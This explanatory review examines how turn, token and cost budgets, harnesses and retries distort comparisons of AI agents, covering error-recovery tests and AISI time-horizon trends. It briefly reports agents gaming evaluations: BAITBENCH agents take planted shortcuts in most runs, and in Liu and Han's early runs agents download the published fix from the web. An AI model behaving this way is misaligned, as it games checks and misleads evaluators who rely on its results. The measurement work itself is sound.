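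The trained 4B model did better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states. These shares could be below half because of ties, but the model's average score was no higher either. It tended to do worse early in a run and better later.

During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the quality of single actions fell by 0.10 on a fixed set of states. A correct program earns the same reward on the second turn as on the tenth, which may explain the fall in quality, since a flawed first draft doesn't lower the reward if the model fixes it later.

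The results reversed when the researchers introduced an error first. On FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it left the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model chose the better action 65.7% of the time on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT.

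Those percentages don't show how often either model recovers. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that counting which action wins can't distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from rates of 20% and 10%. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by also letting both models continue to the end. The trained model succeeded from 51.3% of error states on FrozenLake and 38.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained model.

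The trained model also finishes more tasks when nobody inserts an error, so its higher completion rates could partly reflect general ability. The change in action quality is better evidence of improved recovery, because the trained model's actions are no better in ordinary states.

A smaller test on BFCL used tool-call errors that the models had made themselves. Given the same 191 histories, each containing such an error, the trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time and the untrained model 27.2%. The margin of error on that 14-point difference is roughly nine points.

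### BudgetMix and training across budgets

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, varies the budget during training. For each task, it picks a budget at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the maximum, and states it in the prompt. All the attempts that GRPO compares share that budget, and an attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task. Four succeed by turn 3, eight more succeed by turn 10, and four fail. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a ten-turn budget, all twelve successes get the same score of +0.58. With a three-turn budget, the four quick successes get +1.73 and the other twelve attempts get −0.58. Training with the smaller budget therefore favors quick solutions, while larger budgets still reward the agent for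 continuing after a mistake.

For Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake with GRPO, the results were:

| Training | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% | Result at 25% ÷ result at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 0.49 |
| Full budget only | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 0.40 |
| BudgetMix | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 0.51 |

The last column is a simple measure of budget robustness. Ordinary training lowered it, while BudgetMix restored it and kept the gains at the full budget. Averaged over the four tasks, both model sizes and all three training methods, BudgetMix beat full-budget training by 7.5 points at 25% of the budget, 5.3 at 50%, 4.0 at 75% and about 1.3 at the full budget. BudgetMix also improved single actions in ordinary states. Unlike the growing limits described earlier, it uses the same mixture of budgets throughout training.

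An independent study supports the general approach but suggests that there may be a better method than cutting attempts off. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on randomly chosen budgets. One method stopped each attempt at its budget, much as BudgetMix does. Another let attempts run over budget but gave no reward to those that did. On average, stopping attempts scored 7.6 points below the best tested method at each budget, while letting them continue scored 3.3 points below it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the model can still learn from actions taken after the budget runs out.

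Some of their agents learned to fit more work into each turn, making about 1.9 tool calls per turn with a budget of ten turns, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents given ordinary training made about one call per turn at every budget. Zhu and colleagues allowed only one action per turn, so their gains must have come from something other than making more calls per turn.

### How far these results apply

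Counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds makes recovery hard to see, because each new attempt starts without the previous mistake. By this measure, agent B scores 99.8% at six turns even though it can't recover from mistakes, and agent A reaches the same figure at eight turns. Lamb and colleagues measured single attempts and still found that training across budgets helped.

The step-level evidence covers only two tasks, and only FrozenLake has exact scores. On DeepCoder-MT, a program that passes more tests isn't always closer to a correct solution, because a sound approach with one bug may fail every test and a wrong approach may pass the easy ones. The inserted errors are also artificial, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. An agent may find a random wrong move easier to recognize than a mistake that followed from its own misunderstanding.

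All the trained models were small, and larger ones may have less to gain on simple errors. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that advice on recovering from tool errors helped GPT-4o mini, while stronger models already completed the cases where recovery was possible. However, strong models still have trouble with mistakes that produce no error message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 states left by such mistakes in agents' own attempts and had 12 models continue from them. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs. Larger models therefore have plenty of room to improve, but Zhu and colleagues' results don't show that training would improve their recovery.

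### Why a steep curve isn't proof of recovery

Another agent could produce the same curve as agent A without ever recovering from a mistake. Suppose it makes no errors, but 12% of its tasks need six turns, 43% need eight, 30% need ten, 11% need twelve, and it can't do the rest. It would also score 12%, 55%, 85% and 96% with limits of six, eight, ten and twelve turns.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes a similar point about curves that plot success against task length. Some analysts had concluded from such curves that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same curves can arise when the risk of failure stays constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others.

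Repeated runs help distinguish these cases. With eight turns, agent A succeeds on about 55% of its runs at any given task, whereas the error-free agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. But repeated runs can't distinguish A from an agent that never makes mistakes but wastes 30% of its turns at random, such as by rereading files, because the two have exactly the same distribution of results.

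A flat curve can also be misleading, because with more turns, an agent that rarely makes mistakes has little room to improve, however well it recovers from them. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 94% of the time with six turns and almost always with eight.

### Tests that start from an error

To measure recovery, an evaluator can save a run partway through and make two copies, one where the next action is right and one where it is wrong. Each agent then continues from both copies several times, with the same number of turns left. The evaluator repeats this at several budgets.

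Suppose A and B have each completed two of six steps. If the third step succeeds, each has three left. If it fails, A has four left and B can't finish.

| Turns left | A, no error | A, after error | B, no error | B, after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 24% | 73% | 0% |
| 6 | 93% | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 73% | 0% |

A's gap closes as its budget grows, because A needs only extra turns to recover from a mistake. B's gap stays at 73 points. The agent that wastes turns would match A in the copy with no error, but its normal runs don't predict what it would do after an error, which the test would show directly.

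The copy without an error is necessary because an agent may fail for other reasons. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired each run that contained a fault with an otherwise identical run that didn't. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without a fault. In the pairs where they completed that run, they completed only 46.7% of the runs with a fault. In these tests, a change such as a payment went through but its confirmation never arrived, and simply retrying duplicated the change in 53% of trials. Agent A's curve rises because it retries, so the evaluator has to check that its retries haven't repeated changes that had already gone through.

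#### Choosing and inserting the error

One way to insert an error is to change a tool call after the model has written it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 paper, replaced one detail of the first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent could discover the problem only from the result.

The evaluator has to check that the agent saw evidence of the error before relying on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that reports a successful change when the booking is unchanged. An agent could discover this by opening the booking, but it might first tell the customer that the change was made. In 44 runs, agents relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs, so the other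 27 don't show that an agent ignored evidence it already had.

Agents sometimes ignore evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

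*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that a model can respond differently to the same error message depending on whether it appears in the tool's result or in a new user message. All agents in a comparison should therefore receive errors in the same form.

#### Scoring the repair and allowing enough turns

Finishing the task doesn't prove that an agent repaired its mistake. Dokme and colleagues found that in one part of their test, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. They therefore scored the repair separately from the task. Before testing any model, they also looked for a sequence of permitted actions that would fix each error. They found one for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not settle the other 57. Without this check, an evaluator may blame an agent for not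 fixing an error that can't be fixed.

A test of recovery should cover a wide range of turns remaining after the error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in computer tasks, typically within two steps but in one case after 78. In web tasks they recovered from 32.8%, typically within three steps, with the slowest recovery taking 48. The typical times may be underestimates, because any recovery that needed more steps than the run had left counted as a failure. An evaluator could start with 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns after the error, then go higher if agents are still recovering at 20.

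## Comparing systems that had different allowances

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem. By November, it was allowing Gemini 3 Pro 1 million tokens per problem. McFadyen and colleagues list both results in their survey of published tests. Anyone who compared the two scores directly would credit Gemini 3 Pro with any improvement that came from the larger budget.

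Readers can tell that systems had different caps only if the sources report them. Besides the missing token, turn and time limits described earlier, 46% of the surveyed sources did not state how many answers a model could submit, and 56% did not state how many attempts it made at each task.

If a source does give the limits and the system with the smaller budget scored higher, its lead is probably real and may be understated, since extra budget usually helps. If the system with the larger budget scored higher, the scores don't establish which system is better. An evaluator with complete logs can rescore that system's runs at the smaller limit, as long as the agent didn't know its budget. Otherwise, someone has to rerun one of the systems.

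### Equal caps that favor one system

An equal cap can still be unfair if it cuts off one system more often than the other. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open-weight models mathematics and science questions with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B, which generates long reasoning before answering, ran out of tokens on 60% of the science questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B ran out on 0.5%. The models had no tools, but the same problem affects agents.

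On 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest at the largest limit, with 71%, but Qwen scored highest among the problems that all four models finished, with 87%. On the science questions, GPT-OSS beat Qwen by 86% to 65% even among those that all four finished, so the limit alone doesn't explain GPT-OSS's lead there.

Comparing only finished tasks also introduces a bias, because the tasks that a verbose model finishes tend to be easy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives an example in which only completed runs have scores. A small Qwen model's average score fell when its budget grew, partly because the average now included weaker runs that had not finished under the smaller budget. In settings with at least three completed runs at every budget, the score barely changed, from 0.81 with a short budget to 0.82 with a long one.

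A large difference in the share of runs that end at the cap is the warning sign. In Liu's planning test, for example, a limit of twice the reference number of tool calls would have affected all ten runs at fivefold compression but none of the ten with full history.

The best fix is to raise the cap for both systems until neither reaches it often. METR (2026) did this when it compared its own simple harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, running Claude Opus 4.5 in both. It measured each system's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Both harnesses had 8 million tokens per task, but Claude Code's results showed little sign of levelling off by then. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed, so the original cap had probably not put Claude Code at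 much of a disadvantage.

### Caps below the point where curves cross

Two systems can change places as the budget grows, in which case a test at one cap picks a winner that holds only on one side of the crossing. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found this on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems:

| Token limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% |
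| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% |

The lead at 512 tokens was not statistically significant, but the others were. LLaMA is the better choice when the limit is 256 tokens, though this may be because it writes shorter answers rather than because it reasons better at that length. The researchers report checks for unfinished answers only at 4,096 tokens, far above the limit at which the ranking changes, so the checks can't show which explanation is right.

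The ranking of agents can also change with the budget. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents that work on 3D scenes, scored their saved work at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Over that range, one configuration's overall score rose by 12 points and another's by 28, and the ranking changed. Earlier sections described two more reversals. ERNIE-4.5 overtook GPT-5.2 when models could ask three clarifying questions instead of one. Zhu and colleagues' trained models mostly lost to the untrained ones at a quarter of the budget but beat them at the full budget.

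If a published comparison gives results at only one cap, and at least one system was still improving there, the ranking may reverse at another budget. To check, evaluators can score both systems at several budgets and test the difference on each side of any apparent crossing, since two nearly equal curves can cross by chance. Lamb and colleagues point out that results at different budgets aren't independent, because they share the same trained model and many of the same tasks. Winning at five budgets is therefore weaker evidence than winning five independent comparisons.

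The budget at which two performance curves cross is sometimes the most useful result. METR describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest amount of money at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same amount. Agents often do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so this measure shows where it becomes worth hiring a person. The measure is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and if the agent does better at every budget, the curves never cross.

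### Differences in harness, feedback or retries

A score difference caused by the harness can be mistaken for a difference between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, 45.9% in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scale's leaderboard also caps turns, so the cap could explain part of the gap.

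A pair of scores like this doesn't show how much the result would change if someone ran the same setup twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this with seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard software repairs, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best across the models.

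Some combinations of model and harness did affect the results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 14 percentage points more of the hard repairs in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On a larger set of repairs, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Liu and Han link the lower score to responses that hit the output cap, which OpenCode does not continue. They also discarded early runs with web access because the agents had downloaded the published fix in 71% of them. It therefore helps to check whether agents had network access as well as which harness they used.

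Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time. A report of a harness difference that small should also include the difference between two runs with identical settings.

The usual fix is to run both models in the same harness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this when measuring how often agents take a planted shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In their makers' own harnesses, GPT-5.4 took the shortcut in 50.9% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%. In OpenCode, the rates were 58.0% and 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, so *BAITBENCH* found no significant harness effect. But the gap between the models fell from about 20 points to nine. Because a comparison of models depends on that gap, the right test here is whether the gap changed.

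Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another. The measured size of that advantage depends on which other models are included in the comparison. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher in the Goose harness than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. Leaving one other model out of the calculation reduced this to 1.9 points. Reporting each model's scores in both a shared harness and its own gives readers a better idea of the range.

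Retries and feedback can make one system appear better than another when the two are equally capable. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the combination roughly doubled success on Humanity's Last Exam, so a system tested with both would score about twice as high as an identical one that had a single chance to answer.

Splitting a budget among ten separate attempts also generally helped older models more than newer ones on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks, although the pattern is rough because each benchmark had only six models. A chart that counted the best of ten attempts would therefore make progress look slower than a chart of single attempts. Comparisons should include a score for a single attempt with one answer and no feedback, even if they also report scores under more generous allowances.

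### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's power law implies a limit on how long a task any given budget can reach. If the cheapest successful run on a task that takes a person h hours uses c · hᵅ tokens, a budget of B tokens reaches tasks of up to

h_max = (B / c)^(1/α) hours,

where AISI's estimates of α range from 0.7 to 1.0. Suppose c is a million tokens and α is 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens then reaches tasks of 2.5 hours, and 50 million reaches tasks of 50 hours.

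Now suppose an old model can do one-hour tasks and a new one can do ten-hour tasks. With the smaller budget, the new model will appear to manage only tasks of up to 2.5 hours. Its improvement looks like a factor of 2.5 instead of ten, and its failures on longer tasks look like a lack of ability.

Real tasks follow this pattern only loosely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' ratings of how long coding tasks would take correlated only weakly with the number of tokens agents used (rank correlation 0.32). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A token cap will therefore cut off some tasks that experts rated as short and let agents finish some that they rated as long.

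AISI's rule of thumb also increases more steeply with task length than its formula does. The rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. From one minute to one hour, that is roughly a 1,000-fold increase, whereas the formula with α = 1 gives a 60-fold increase. An evaluator who needs a budget for long tasks should estimate it from successful runs on similar tasks.

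### What the cap does to trends

For cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon of the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The effect on weaker models is smaller, so the larger budget also makes progress look faster. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

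AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that, with the 2.5 million cap, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a trend of that speed became 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

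AISI kept the smaller cap for its trend because it makes results comparable over time. It also found that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The capped trend is a reasonable measure of what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, but it understates what they can do with more. There is no obvious larger cap that would fix this permanently. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at different budgets and found that performance kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no plateau.

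Anyone reading a trend across models should check whether every model had the same budget and whether the newest models were still improving at the cap. Evaluators can address both problems by fitting the trend at two or more shared budgets and publishing each doubling time with its budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR checks, after the runs finish, whether the model had enough tokens. It also warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

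Equal percentage gains in a time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steeper trend at a larger budget could partly reflect which part of this scale the models are moving through.

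### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher score for a new model can mean that it solves new tasks, or that it solves the same tasks more often or with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI separate these possibilities:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs.
- **Reliability** is its success rate on those tasks.
- **Efficiency** is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

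McFadyen and colleagues measured how reach, reliability and efficiency changed with newer models on six benchmarks. Reach improved on all six, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On capture-the-flag, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench tasks, reach improved most on the harder tasks. They conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability.

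Part of this conclusion follows from looking at large budgets. At a large budget, if isolated successes are ignored, a model's score is its reach multiplied by its reliability. Suppose an old model reaches 40% of tasks and solves them 60% of the time, for a score of 24%, while a new one reaches 60% and solves them 80% of the time, for 48%. Halving the tokens either model needs would not change its score unless the budget was still stopping some runs. At a small budget, the same saving could raise the score a lot.

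The analysis also doesn't divide the total improvement into shares for reach, reliability and efficiency, because it measures the first two as proportions and the third in the logarithm of tokens, which aren't directly comparable. Still, the distinction helps explain why matched budgets matter. A new model that gains mainly in efficiency will have its biggest lead at a small cap, while one that gains in reach on long tasks may show no lead until the cap is large.

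One source of bias is that newer models reach harder tasks, which use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues addressed this by comparing efficiency only on tasks that every model could solve, and the main pattern held. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Larger tasks or more compute for the same work

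*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that rising token use alone doesn't show that recent progress depends on using more and more compute for each task. A model may use more compute because it is doing a larger job, or because it needs more compute for the same amount of work. Redwood proposes telling these apart by measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the job.

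Suppose a model does one-hour jobs for $5 each, and a person charges $100 an hour. If the model's successor does ten-hour jobs for $50 each, it still costs 5% as much as the person. If it charges $500 instead, it costs 50% as much, and if cost kept rising this much faster than job length, later models would soon cost more than the person.

AISI's power law mostly supports Redwood's point. When the exponent α is 1, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay constant as tasks get longer. When α is 0.7, a task ten times as long needs only about half as many tokens per hour. But the power law describes the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and ordinary runs may use many more.

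The increase from 2 hours to 14 seems to combine both effects. The budget grew 20-fold while the horizon grew sevenfold, so the allowance per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. Actual use probably rose by a different amount, since many runs end before the cap. The runs still cost little compared with human work. In AISI's March 2026 tests with a 50-million-token limit, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while 14 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $1,400.

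Redwood's claim that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost is a judgment, illustrated with graphs of invented data. A study could test it by tracking the cost of successful runs and the human cost of the same tasks across several generations of models. If the cost of runs grows faster than the human cost, newer models cost more for the same amount of work.

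### Trading training compute for test-time compute

A larger allowance can also hide a difference in training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how many extra tokens make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

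Ruiloba Portilla says the trade takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens, which would be 25 times as many. The figures given differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both numbers fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude. The increase in computing may be smaller than the increase in tokens, because models with less training are often smaller and do less computing per token.

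These are averages over different models, so age and design could explain some of the gap. Comparing two models released together reduces this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-support test. The exchange rate therefore depends on the task, and it no longer applies once extra tokens stop helping.

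If two models have the same score but one needed 14 times as many tokens to reach it, that model may be near its plateau while the other still has room to improve. Publishing token use beside the score lets readers see this.

### Matching on turns, tokens or money

Even a careful evaluator has to decide what "the same allowance" means, and the choice can decide the winner. Suppose one agent adds 5,000 tokens to its history on each turn and another adds 1,000. Each rereads its whole history every turn, and the second agent's tokens cost ten times as much. If the first agent gets 40 turns, the second gets:

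| Matched on | Turns for the second agent |
|---|---|
| Turns | 40 |
| Tokens | 90 |
| Money | 28 |

Matching systems on turns favors agents that do a lot in each turn. Matching on tokens favors large models, as well as agents that read and write little, and matching on money favors models with low prices. Converting one unit into another, as described earlier, doesn't remove these advantages, because the conversion rate differs between systems.

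In Liu and Han's comparison of three harnesses, the most expensive cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. The harness that sent the least text per step sometimes used the most tokens overall, because the model took more steps in it.

The choice of what to match should therefore depend on the decision the test will inform. A company choosing between two products should compare them at equal cost, or at equal time if customers are waiting. A researcher studying whether feedback helps should match on turns. For estimating what a model could do for someone with a given amount of computing power, tokens are a better choice, corrected for model size where the developer discloses it. If the evaluator records all these measures, the same runs can often support all three comparisons. The evidence that a system is better is much stronger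 if it leads in all three than if it leads in only one.

For tasks where solutions vary in quality, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings to put agents' solutions at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on a common scale. Elo ratings turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into points, and a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss.

Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. If one group contains ten attempts and another contains 100, the best of the 110 is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold budget would therefore have improved more by starting over repeatedly, if something could pick out the best attempt. Several agents beat that rate at small budgets, but their gains slowed as the budget grew. Budgets on this scale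 are measured in tokens, so the scale doesn't correct for differences in price or model size.

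## Deciding how far to test and what to report

Low-budget results show how an agent performs when a user spends little on it, while high-budget results show what it could do for a well-funded user, such as an attacker. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise that could take it past the threshold at which safety measures are needed. If the evaluator published only the 5%, a government assessing the risk might think that was the most the model could do.

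High-budget results also indicate what may become cheap later. AISI points out that falling token prices let more people afford larger budgets. An attack that costs $60 today would cost $6 with the same model if token prices fell by 90%.

Evaluators had less reason to worry about this with earlier agents, which often lost track of their work or failed to recover from setbacks, so a larger budget mostly added expense. AISI and Irregular found that by November 2025 the newest models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators usually allowed in cybersecurity tests. McFadyen and colleagues now recommend reporting capability over a range of budgets. Brown agrees, and also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks (the policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards) to account for realistic high-compute use.

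### The earlier argument for controlling cost

In 2024 the concern was that large budgets made agents look better than they were. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) retested three elaborate coding agents alongside some very simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One alternative called a language model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the program passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best elaborate agent's. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this alternative, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

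Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators should control for cost even if they only want to find better designs, because anyone can raise accuracy by retrying. They cited AlphaCode, an older programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They proposed plotting accuracy against cost and looking for the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both.

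*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) put this into practice a year later. On average, fewer than a third of the models it tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and in one comparison a ninefold difference in cost came with a difference of only two points in accuracy. Which models were on the frontier also depended on whether the budget was measured in tokens or cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks, but on the cost frontier in only one.

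On such a plot, each agent is usually a single point. A budget sweep adds points for the same agent at other budgets, so a reader can see how much its score depends on the budget. This helps with both inflated scores at large budgets and underestimated ability at small ones.

### When a single budget is enough

A company that has already fixed its budget can reasonably test at that budget and ignore results at other budgets. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know which model is better, from developers choosing a model for a product. They advise developers to measure cost in dollars, because substitute measures can mislead. In June 2024, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B from the same provider, although a chart from Mistral made their costs look about the same.

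A model's maker has customers with many different budgets, so results at one setting won't be useful to all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes results from CursorBench, a coding test run by the software company Cursor. Fable scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort, where it cost $3.53 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort and cost $5.69 per task. Someone with $4 to spend per task would learn more from Fable's medium-effort result than from its maximum-effort result. Even a company with a fixed limit should occasionally test one higher budget to find out whether the limit is too low.

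Another objection is that most readers want one number. A plain score is enough if it levels off early, as on HealthBench, though someone has to test a range of budgets once to establish that. If the score is still rising, the evaluator can still give one number and state the test conditions in the same sentence. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its test suite. With those conditions attached, the figure would be hard to mistake for a general limit on the model's ability.

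#### Using a cap to separate strong models

A better argument for a low cap, from METR's note on capability measures, is that it can keep a test from becoming too easy. The note cites AISI, which could not calculate the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks without its cap of 2.5 million tokens. If a model nearly always succeeds even on the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 80% within the data.

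This is a good reason to publish a capped result, but not to publish it alone. A tight cap can make a more capable but wordier model score below a weaker one. The cap also helps only temporarily, since Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest tasks even with it in place. AISI is building harder tests, which would separate strong models without capping them. Until an evaluator has such tests, it can publish the capped horizon for ranking models and the uncapped success rates beside it.

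### What a sweep costs

If an evaluator scores one long run at several cut-offs, the cost of a sweep depends mostly on the largest budget and the number of repeats. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 per model. Irregular's runs with 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost an average of $13 for a whole evaluation, so a small team could easily afford a sweep on it.

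When each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, the budget needed for further improvement rises steeply. In AISI's hypothetical example, success rises from 5% to 30% as the budget grows 25-fold, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Evaluators can't keep doubling the budget until every curve is flat, so the practical aim is to test far enough for the decision at hand.

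Estimating a curve precisely also takes a lot of compute. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied a simpler kind of budget, the number of answers a model generates before a checker picks the best. They point out that someone who picks a good budget from a curve has looked at every point first, so the margins of error must cover all the budgets at once, and a margin calculated for the chosen point alone is too narrow. With a standard method and a 100-question benchmark, estimating the results for 64 budgets to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence takes 192,000 answers.

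According to Sarkar and Baichoo, most of that effort goes toward reducing the wrong kind of uncertainty. At the largest budget, about three quarters of the variation in correctness comes from differences between questions. Because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, this variation adds no uncertainty to the score if every question is repeated. Their numbers don't apply to turns, but choosing a budget after seeing the results is a problem there too. An evaluator can address it with little extra work by picking a budget from the sweep and then doing fresh runs at that budget before publishing the score.

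### Choosing the largest budget

The slope at the cap is the first thing to check. If the score is still climbing and the evaluator can afford more, the cap should go up. When money is the constraint, Irregular proposes looking at cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

The total includes failed attempts. For a single task with independent attempts, the measure is the average amount someone would spend retrying until one succeeds. AISI expects it to be high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then fall, and eventually rise again as extra turns go to runs that have already gone wrong. Curves from AISI's and Irregular's difficult challenges had this shape.

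Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each with a cap of 80 turns, and scores the 100 runs at three cut-offs:

| Turn cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $60 | $6.00 | – |
| 40 | 30 | $120 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 80 | 40 | $240 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

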